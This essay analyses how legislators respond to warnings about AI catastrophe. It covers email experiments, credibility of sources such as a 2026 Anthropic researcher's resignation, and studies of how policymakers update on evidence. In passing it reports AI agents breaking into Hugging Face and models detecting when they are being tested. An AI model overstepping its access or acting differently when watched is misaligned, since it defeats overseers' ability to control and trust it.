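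Cost estimates raised the open rate only among Democrats, 28.4 percent of whom opened the email with costs, compared with 19.3 percent for the one with national figures. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4 and 17.8 percent. Only 11.3 percent of Republicans opened the email with state figures but no costs. Republicans had shown more interest in cost estimates than Democrats when surveyed, so the survey was a poor guide to which emails legislators would open.

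Purtle and colleagues also found no sign that the extra opens led to further engagement. About 3 percent of each group clicked through to the policy brief in the first email, regardless of the subject line, and 16 legislators in total asked to consult the researcher. Most people who open such an email never click the link, so they recommend putting the most important evidence in the email itself.

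Even the difference in how often legislators opened the emails is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same building wouldn't receive different emails and compare them. But legislators in one state tend to behave alike, and there are only 50 states. When the analysis allows for this, the odds of opening the email with costs could be anywhere from about half to more than two and a half times the odds of opening the one with national figures. The difference may have arisen because the three groups contained different kinds of states.

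State figures did not help in the trial, which is mildly encouraging for arguments about AI catastrophe, because a disaster that affects everyone is hard to present as a problem for Ohio in particular. But the trial tested local statistics, and a local employer or a worried constituent might have more influence.

Legislators may also want to know how many people agree with the sender. Stevens and Willems (2024) studied 158 interest groups that dealt with the European Commission on 65 policy issues. Groups gained more influence over the Commission's agenda by emphasising how much support they had than by emphasising expert information, although the advantage depended partly on how prominent the issue was. Commissioners don't stand for election, so elected legislators might care even more about public support. However, the study was observational, and groups with popular causes, which have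 the most support to advertise, might have succeeded without mentioning it.

### When opponents reply

A legislator who reads a warning about AI will usually hear the other side as well, perhaps from a company's lobbyist. Winett and colleagues showed no one an opposing message, but their legislators still agreed more with the objections after reading the story, as though they had come up with the opposing arguments themselves.

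*Competing with big business* did test opposing messages, though not on legislators. Participants read messages in favour of taxing alcohol or sugary drinks, or of banning the companies that make them from sponsoring sport. Some messages told a story, and others used inoculation, which means warning people about an argument opponents are likely to make and answering it in advance. About two weeks later, participants read the industry's case against the policies.

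At first, only the story raised support for the policy more than a description of the size of the health problem did, and the inoculation message appeared to do little. After participants read the industry's arguments, however, both the story and the inoculation message had protected support. Measuring opinion only on the first day would have missed this benefit of inoculation. Experiments that count clicks have the same limitation because they don't measure whether a message protects support against later opposing arguments.

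Inoculation could apply to AI because the objections are predictable. An email about loss of control could warn the legislator that people will call the danger science fiction, then describe what researchers have already seen models do in tests. This might work, but in the childcare experiment, a message that had persuaded the public failed with legislators.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

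A legislator's office with time for only one email about AI this month may read about extinction and never get to the email about wrongful arrests. The 2023 *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* expressed this worry: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around social, political, economic and environmental harms that researchers have already documented.

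*Big bang, low bar*, by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that we can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. It also recommends a coordinated approach so that specialists don't work inefficiently in isolation. This is reasonable advice for dividing up the work, but it doesn't really answer the objection, which is about what happens when there is too little attention for both.

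In Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. But the subjects were members of the public, who can worry about two things at once without having to choose between them, so the result is much weaker evidence about what legislatures do.

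Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that existential risk was crowding out immediate concerns about AI in the wider debate, and found few. Attention to immediate concerns had not fallen as talk of existential risk spread, and in some cases it had grown. But interest in AI of every kind was growing at the same time, so immediate concerns might have received even more attention otherwise.

A field experiment could test whether warning legislators about extinction draws their attention away from present harms. Researchers could send a briefing on extinction to half of all state legislative offices, then email every office a few weeks later about wrongful arrests. If the offices that received the briefing clicked less on the second email, that would be evidence of such an effect. The experiment would probably miss a subtle effect, though, because at a click rate of about 3 percent, even a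 sample of 7,300 offices could reliably detect only a drop of about a third or more.

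## Who is believed, and why motives are suspected

Few legislators can check a claim about machine learning themselves, so when they read a warning about AI, they judge the person who gave it. This judgement, which researchers call source credibility, covers both competence (whether the person knows enough to be right) and interest (whether the person would say the same thing if it were false).

Expertise and independence often conflict, because many of the people who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that sell them. Outsiders are more independent, but most have never seen an unreleased model.

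### Why a costly warning is harder to dismiss

Suppose Ruth Pell, the invented state senator, thinks there is a 20 percent chance AI is seriously dangerous. An executive tells her it is. She thinks an executive would say so 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because the warning makes the product sound powerful. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate to only about 27 percent.

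Now suppose an engineer gives up her job to say the same thing. Pell thinks an engineer would do this 10 percent of the time if the danger were real and 1 percent if it weren't. Starting again from a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, Pell should move to about 71 percent.

However, Pell heard from this engineer because the engineer resigned, not because she was picked at random. On the same made-up numbers, about ten engineers would resign from a company of 1,000 even without a serious danger, and about 100 would resign with one. A single resignation from a company that size should therefore reassure Pell. To judge what a resignation means, she needs to know how many others left and whether the colleagues who stayed agree with the engineer.

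Someone who gives up a salary to issue a warning probably believes it, but may still be wrong.

### Eminent scientists and the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument, evidence or probability, so anyone who became more worried after reading it was relying almost entirely on who had signed it.

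A legislator can reasonably rely on the signatories' authority in this way. She can't assess the technical case, but she can see that people who built the field take the danger seriously, and that many of them have no commercial interest in saying so. The statement made it harder to dismiss the worry as one only outsiders hold, and advocates still show lawmakers the list of signatories.

But the list gives little indication of how large the danger is, because a scientist who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another who put it at 50 percent could both have signed. Someone can also know how neural networks work without knowing how companies and governments will use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the catastrophic argument is mostly about how they will be used. Machine-learning researchers know that respected colleagues disagree, so a list of names probably persuades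 them less than it persuades legislators.

### Whom machine-learning researchers trusted in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. The question assumes the organisations are competent, so the answers reflect trust in their motives.

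Researchers rated their trust in organizations from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among technology companies, researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft relatively more, and Facebook the least of the American companies.

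The American public, surveyed in 2018, rated the US military 1.56, while researchers working in the United States rated it 0.73. The public rated the United Nations only 1.06. A general's endorsement might therefore make a warning more persuasive to voters but less persuasive to researchers.

Only 17 percent of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't. The results also date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced only that March that it would stop being purely non-profit, and researchers may feel differently about the company now. Trusting an organisation to govern AI is also different from believing what it says. For example, a researcher can object to the military's aims and still accept its account of a cyberattack.

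The best comparison for policymakers is the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, which also predates ChatGPT. In it, state legislators of both parties ranked academics highly on AI's ethical and social questions.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

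Coxon was qualified to speak on some matters. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and was a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But he had worked at OpenAI until July, so he had been at Anthropic for about ten weeks at most. He also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but working closely with the models doesn't give anyone special access to that kind of fact.

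His motives were harder to question. He gave up a job at one of the leading AI companies and said he was leaving the industry. A sceptic could say he gained an enormous audience, but he couldn't have counted on one.

Evan Hubinger, a colleague who had stayed at Anthropic and leads its Alignment Science team, then agreed with him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies.

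This agreement only partly answers the objection that people who resign are unusual, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post. Marks's remark about seniority also conflicts with the 2022 survey of published AI researchers, in which junior people were more worried. Both may be right, since senior staff at an AI company are a small and self-selected part of the profession.

Anthropic responded that it would keep testing its models for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases, according to The Straits Times (*US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*).

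### The charge of fear marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reports that people widely took Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing. The two explanations differ on whether the post helped the company.

It seems more likely that Hubinger meant what he wrote than that he was using fear as marketing, though his sincerity doesn't show that 10 percent is the right number. Fear marketing is possible, since investors may pay more for a company whose technology sounds world-changing. But the share sale can't explain why Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar warnings long before it. A general wish to sound powerful might explain the executives' warnings, but it fits Hinton less well. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling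 the product it hopes to build is also a strange way to attract them.

### How Congress and the president responded

The Anthropic researchers' warnings drew a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI company staff, including from members who don't often engage with the subject, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker to convene a special session on AI.

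Several of the most outspoken members of Congress already had a position. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill he already supported, which would require a way to shut AI systems down. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Coxon's thread "highly concerning", but he also recalled being shocked a year earlier when Musk put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn (2026), in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, called the warning alarming but "far from surprising", then moved on to child abuse material, copyright and electricity prices. The resignation mainly gave members like these an occasion to speak, though it may have changed more minds among those who had said little before.

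President Trump dismissed the warning and criticized the people giving it. Asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any", and that he worried about losing to China instead (Mason, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Three days later he said "very negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen (Reuters, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). He went on to call the fear a hoax and to attack Amodei (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

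His administration may have been less united. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned, but most of the administration wanted to speed AI up (*‘It’s going to be fine’*, 2026). The source works in the industry, so this account also deserves some caution.

### Did the resignation cause a Senate bill?

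Two days after Coxon's post, people close to the negotiations said his resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate, according to Semafor's report, as summarised by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The senators involved were Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

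Work on the bill began before the resignation, so Coxon may have made the senators hurry but can't have been the reason they started. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that Klobuchar said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the August recess.

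It is impossible to tell how much of the senators' urgency came from one post, because other events that week may have contributed. On 9 September, OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety rules, and California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier.

The urgency didn't last either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election. In November, Cruz said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. The warning had drawn attention and public statements within days, but in this case it hadn't led to a law.

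### What 10 percent means inside and outside a laboratory

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios suggests that people in AI labs can use a p(doom) of 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs compare the number with the risks they accept in ordinary life, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

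Legislators and researchers each notice something about Hubinger's number that the other group misses. Crash rates for planes come from counting flights and accidents, whereas Hubinger's number is a judgement about a system that nobody has built yet. A legislator who treats it like a crash rate overestimates the evidence behind it. But researchers who hear only an admission of uncertainty can underestimate the number's practical importance. If an aircraft designer said, "I'm very unsure, but there may be a 10 percent chance that it crashes", the uncertainty wouldn't reassure a regulator.

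People also mix up the figures when they repeat them. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, a little over three years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. Amodei's 25 percent was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, but Hubinger is worried about future superintelligence, so he presumably puts most of the risk in the later years.

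Many AI researchers had already given a figure of 10 percent or more in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though not for a period as short as ten years. Someone who gives a legislator a p(doom) should probably say what the disaster is, by when it might happen and what the number is based on. Without those details, a listener can easily take the number as either a measurement or a publicity stunt.

### Company leaders who ask for rules

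Politicians who distrust the AI industry sometimes believe its executives, because executives see results that outsiders don't and their calls for regulation can seem to go against their own interests. Senator Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of large companies, cited Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

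Whether a company's call for rules goes against its interests depends on the rules. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, noticed that executives who warned about existential danger also supported measures that, in his view, would exempt their companies from competition law and let them help write the regulations. At a hearing on 30 September he objected to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He distrusted the executives and said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity, but he still favoured regulation and proposed making companies liable for harm that their AI agents cause.

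Anthropic met the same suspicion in October, when the press obtained a bill the company had drafted and shared with congressional offices. The draft would let the government ask a judge to block a model only if the model was likely to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in the very near future. It would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading companies had done, but weaker than a competing House bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

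Many safety advocates were angrier. They said Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Critics also pointed out that AI companies might pay the evaluators who judge their models. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language, and that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill unless it limited state regulation. thezvi reports and rejects his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

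Cimino may well be right about the votes. But if an executive calls the danger extreme and then proposes modest rules, listeners will wonder whether the warning or the bill better reflects what the company believes.

### Lobbyists, advocates and who pays them

Industry lobbyists know what a rule would cost and how companies would carry it out, which a small legislative office struggles to find out on its own. But their clients pay them to oppose rules that reduce profits. Blackburn accuses large technology companies of spending tens of millions of dollars to fight safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate's nine private AI forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, while the public and press had no chance to assess the executives' claims.

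The industry's main reply is that regulation would handicap American companies in a race with China. This could be true even though it suits the industry to say it. Companies also disagree about regulation. In Illinois, trade groups opposed a bill to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. When companies that would have to follow a rule support it, legislators have some reason to doubt a lobbyist who calls it too burdensome.

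Advocacy groups usually have no AI product to sell and can spend years on one subject. But they depend on donors, and a group that concluded the danger was small might lose its funding. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through an intermediary for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics worried that this steered Congress's attention towards extinction risk and away from present harms. A grant from the foundation also helped fund the survey by Zhang and colleagues, who declared no competing interests.

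Defenders of the funding can reply that congressional offices badly need technical staff, that members remain free to ignore a fellow's advice, and that donors who fear a catastrophe are trying to prevent it rather than make money. The last point does distinguish this funding from corporate lobbying. But a donor with no financial motive can still be wrong, and a legislator may not know that several of the experts she hears from share a funder.

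Corporate and foundation money can distort a debate without making anyone insincere. A company hires lobbyists who already dislike regulation, and a foundation supports researchers who already worry about catastrophe. Each speaker may say what they would have said for free, but legislators hear from them more often than from people whom nobody pays. Besides asking whether a speaker is honest, legislators therefore need to look for people who know the subject and have no sponsor.

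A broad coalition can ease suspicion about motives, because one funder's interest in extinction risk can't easily explain support from varied groups. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as the Future of Life Institute.

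Members of a coalition may want the same outcome for different reasons. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups a lot of the credit, but notes that many of their allies cared mainly about child safety and other near-term harms. Senator Blackburn had been willing to compromise until she realised the moratorium would affect laws on children's safety and the use of creators' likenesses. The vote is therefore only weak evidence that senators believed the safety groups' warnings about catastrophe.

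### Government institutes

A government institute that tests AI models could in principle be both competent and independent, because it has technical staff and nothing to sell. Klobuchar wanted the Senate bill to make companies work with government experts to verify and test their models. This would also give those experts evidence that doesn't come only from the companies.

But an institute's independence depends on the politicians above it. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Senate bill from February 2026 would authorise it to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Working with industry may give its staff better access to models, but it also gives critics a reason to call them captured by industry. And when a president has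 called the danger a hoax, an alarming report from his own government's institute would be much harder to dismiss than a reassuring one, which would have trouble convincing anyone who wasn't already reassured.

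## How lawmakers change their minds when shown research

A legislator who reads a warning and trusts its source still has to decide how far to change their view. Researchers have studied how politicians and officials do this, but only in policy fields other than AI, such as school enrolment, tax collection, veterans' bills and rent control. Any of the experimental results below might therefore not hold for a warning about catastrophe.

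### How far evidence should move someone

To judge whether officials respond too much or too little to a study, researchers need a standard to compare them with. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use Bayesian updating. Under this rule, the new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the new evidence, each weighted by its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The rule can be written as:

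new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + variance of the evidence)

Here k is the weight a person gives the evidence. Someone with a k of 0 ignores the study, and someone with a k of 1 adopts its result outright.

Suppose Ruth Pell, the invented state senator, thinks independent audits would catch 20 percent of the serious faults in AI systems, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A small trial then finds that audits catch 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variances are 100 and 400, so k, the weight she should give the trial, is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. Pell should raise her estimate by a fifth of the 30-point gap, to 26 percent. She should also become slightly more confident, with her standard deviation falling from 10 points to about 9.

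Now suppose she ignores the trial's uncertainty and treats it as just as reliable as her own view. Then k is 0.5 and her estimate jumps to 35 percent. She has moved two and a half times as far as she should, and she is also too sure of the answer.

Giving every study the same weight as her own view would also make her underreact to a good study. If a large trial with a standard deviation of 5 points had found the same 50 percent, she should have given it a weight of 0.8 and moved to 44 percent, but with equal weights she would have stopped at 35 percent again.

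A lawmaker who barely changes an estimate after seeing research isn't necessarily stubborn, because under the updating rule, people with precise earlier estimates should change them only a little. The rule applies whether or not the earlier estimate was sensible.

### Uncertainty that officials overlook

Between 2017 and 2019, Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers and mid-level ministry staff rather than elected politicians. The others were researchers and aid agency staff. Each person estimated how much a cash-transfer or school-meals programme would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw two invented study results, one of which was two points above or below their own estimate, and gave their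 probabilities again. Some saw the results with narrow confidence intervals, some with wide ones and some with none.

The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to the evidence. People tended to give more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. The difference was 0.17 in one analysis. When Vivalt and Coville included only people whose weights fell between 0 and 1, it shrank to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

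The evidence that people neglected confidence intervals is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the three main tests. Vivalt and Coville then simulated how someone with both biases would respond to six studies. This person would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased person would expect 4.1. The biased person's 95 percent range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. If the simulation is right, these officials would be slightly too optimistic and much too confident in their estimates.

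They did notice uncertainty when allocating money. In another part of the experiment, 308 people divided funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choices. People who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. An advocate who is candid about the uncertainty of AI risk might therefore get a research programme rather than a law.

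Elected politicians also respond to the reliability of a study, though probably not enough. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Most then learned the result of a real study. When revising their guesses, they gave the study about a third of the weight on average and their original guess about two-thirds.

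Officials' responses varied widely around this average. Twenty-eight percent didn't change their estimate, 15 percent moved away from the study's result, and 13 percent moved past it. Some of this variation is probably due to rounding, since the tablet accepted answers only in fairly large steps.

The officials gave more weight to larger studies. A study from Colombia had 1,420 participants, and one from Jamaica had 130. If only sample size mattered, the Colombian study should have counted about 11 times as much relative to the officials' earlier views, but Hjort and colleagues calculate that it counted only 1.8 times as much. They can't tell whether the officials trusted the large study too little or the small one too much.

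Nakajima (2021) found that state and local education officials in the United States also preferred larger studies, as well as studies from places similar to their own. They did not prefer experiments to observational studies, even though a good experiment is usually much better at showing what caused a result. If legislators think similarly, they may overlook how researchers set up an alarming AI test.

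Sample sizes seem easier to understand than confidence intervals. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how many tokens they would pay for study results of varying precision. A Bayesian would have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least. The workers offered 22 and 17 when shown confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when shown equivalent sample sizes, which is closer to the Bayesian amounts but still far from them. They also paid more for a 99 percent interval than for a 95 percent interval that contained the same information, so many had probably misunderstood what the intervals meant.

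This advice should also apply to tests of AI models, because researchers can count the results. "The model did this in 12 of 1,000 runs" is probably clearer to a legislator than an interval around 1.2 percent. However, a large sample can mislead people about extinction risk. The 2023 AI Impacts survey's thousands of respondents don't make its 5 percent estimate of that risk precise, but a legislator who has learned to trust large studies could easily think they do.

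### From a changed belief to a changed policy

The Brazilian officials gave their new estimates minutes after seeing the evidence, so that experiment doesn't show whether research changes what governments do. Hjort and colleagues tested this at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters, which studies had shown make people more likely to pay their taxes. Thirty-eight percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

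About 32 percent of the municipalities in the comparison group adopted the policy. Attending the 45-minute session raised the chance of adoption by about 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21. Most of the invited mayors didn't attend, so the average increase across all invited municipalities was closer to 4 points, or roughly 34 municipalities.

Reminder letters are an unusually easy policy to adopt because they are cheap, bring in money and offend few people. The mayors also heard about them from an organization they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research might have worked just as well.

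AI laws are much harder to adopt than a policy of sending letters. The costs fall on powerful companies, and if a law works, nobody sees its main benefit, because the disaster it prevents never happens. A mayor can tell the finance office to send letters, but a state senator can't pass a law alone. The Brazilian result is therefore a better guide to small steps one office can take, such as asking an agency for a report on AI incidents, than to votes on major legislation.

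*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that comes closer to lawmaking. Zelizer worked for the Veterans Caucus of an unnamed state legislature and briefed legislators one-on-one on randomly selected bills about veterans. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 bills.

Briefings made legislators 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill, so if 10 of 100 legislators would have done so anyway, about 16 would after a briefing. Most of the briefings were favourable, but one pointed out a flaw in the bill's drafting, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor or vote for that bill. This suggests that they were responding to the briefing's content and not just to the attention, although this was only one bill.

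The Niskanen Center reports that legislators who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed changed their positions too. A study that compares briefed legislators with everyone else could therefore underestimate the effect of briefings, because some "unbriefed" legislators will have heard the content from a colleague.

Zelizer argues that many legislators hold back from supporting a bill because they aren't sure what it would do. This is probably also true of technical AI bills, such as one requiring companies to report incidents, and a briefing could help. But Zelizer's briefings came from inside the legislature and concerned bills for veterans, whom few legislators want to oppose. He also found that information had the largest effect when it came from someone similar to the recipient. An outside group warning of extinction would probably have less effect, so 60 percent is better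 read as a hopeful upper figure for AI than as a forecast.

Research can also change what legislators say in public. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) describe a trial of the SCOPE programme, which ran from April 2020 to March 2021. They emailed fact sheets written by academics to randomly selected state legislators on health committees, and to their staff. These legislators published 24 percent more social media posts with research language about COVID-19 than the comparison group. They also published 67 percent more posts with technical language, such as statistical methods, but 31 percent fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge.

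SCOPE is evidence that legislators changed their public stance, but not that they changed their beliefs, since a legislator can quote a statistic to support a position they already held. The timing probably helped, because members of health committees constantly needed something to say about COVID-19 during the pandemic. Fact sheets about AI might get similar use in the weeks after a major incident or a prominent resignation, but less in an ordinary month.

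### When evidence goes against a party's position

Most of these experiments used evidence that didn't threaten anyone's politics, but the political scientist Nathan Lee deliberately chose evidence that did. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022) reports his national survey experiment with local and state policymakers in the United States. He showed them established expert findings on needle exchanges for drug users, bans on genetically modified crops, and rent control. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats.

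Lee compared policymakers who had seen the evidence with others who hadn't, and compared the same people's answers before and after they saw it. Policymakers shifted their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. But they were answering a survey, where changing their minds couldn't hurt their standing with voters, donors or colleagues.

Research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit one's existing beliefs, is less encouraging. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to read figures comparing public and private service providers and say which had performed better. The politicians often misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation. Politicians given more evidence relied even more on their existing attitudes, although the researchers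 had expected the additional evidence to overcome the bias.

Many of the mistakes in the Danish study were about what the figures showed, so they can't be explained by confident politicians sensibly sticking to their views. A politician with a strong and well-founded belief in private schools could reasonably give little weight to one set of figures, but should still be able to say which school did better in them.

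Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, required politicians to justify their evaluations, hoping this would make them more careful. Instead, the politicians relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information. They resisted this kind of correction more than members of the public did. Politicians defend positions as part of their job, so a request for reasons may prompt them to argue their side rather than check whether it is right.

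Lee's results and the Danish ones are compatible, because someone can move towards the evidence and still be biased. If a conservative official's opinion of needle exchanges improves after she reads the research, but only by half as much as it should, she would count as persuaded in Lee's experiment but might count as biased in one that tested how she read the figures. Lee also told officials what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to draw the conclusion from the numbers themselves, which gave them more chance of error.

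The subject probably matters too. Whether public or private services are better is one of the main disputes between left and right, so for many politicians the school figures also bore on that wider dispute. By contrast, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials favoured evidence that confirmed their views about programmes for young children. But rent control also divides left from right, and Lee's policymakers still changed their views on it, so a partisan subject doesn't always prevent persuasion. The evidence doesn't establish a rule, but politicians seem most open to research when a finding is clear, answers a practical question and doesn't force them to defend something they have already said.

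Zelizer's briefings raised legislators' overall support for a bill, but mainly among those already inclined to support it. Those who were unlikely to support it stayed unconvinced, so the briefings made positions more polarised even though they contained nonpartisan research.

Discussion may help with this. In another experiment, from Zelizer's dissertation *Legislating while Learning* (2018), group deliberation appeared to reduce the partisan divide over bills. Vivalt and Coville cite an earlier study in which deliberation improved how development officials used evidence. These results are in some tension with the finding that politicians become more biased when they have to justify themselves. Perhaps it matters whether they are working through a question with colleagues or defending an answer, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

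### What changes when the subject is AI catastrophe

Lee could tell policymakers what experts had established, but experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that a legislator should give any one expert's number little weight. Lee's result therefore probably doesn't apply to the claim that AI could kill everyone. It is more likely to apply to narrower claims that specialists can check, such as that some models can detect when researchers are testing them. A legislator could accept that claim and still find extinction far-fetched.

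The Brazilian mayors learned what had happened when other places tried a programme. Nobody can give legislators a comparable record for AI catastrophe, because none has happened, and the years without one are weak evidence about how likely it is. Suppose Pell thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe should lower her confidence in the higher figure only from 50 percent to about 48 percent, because ten such years are very likely under either figure. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, past years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence about the future.

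With so little direct evidence, legislators' prior beliefs and the people they trust will matter more than they did in the experiments. Pell can still apply the Bayesian rule, but she can't use it to work out how precise an expert's guess about an unprecedented event is. The tendency to overlook uncertainty probably carries over to AI safety. It appeared, though not always clearly, among aid officials, mayors and online workers. A single percentage for the chance of extinction also hides far more uncertainty than a study of school enrolment does.

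The effect of party loyalty is harder to predict because the parties are still forming their positions. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which gave Republicans a new reason to reject evidence for those warnings. But some Republicans in Congress had taken the warnings seriously, so rejecting them hadn't become a test of loyalty for the whole party.

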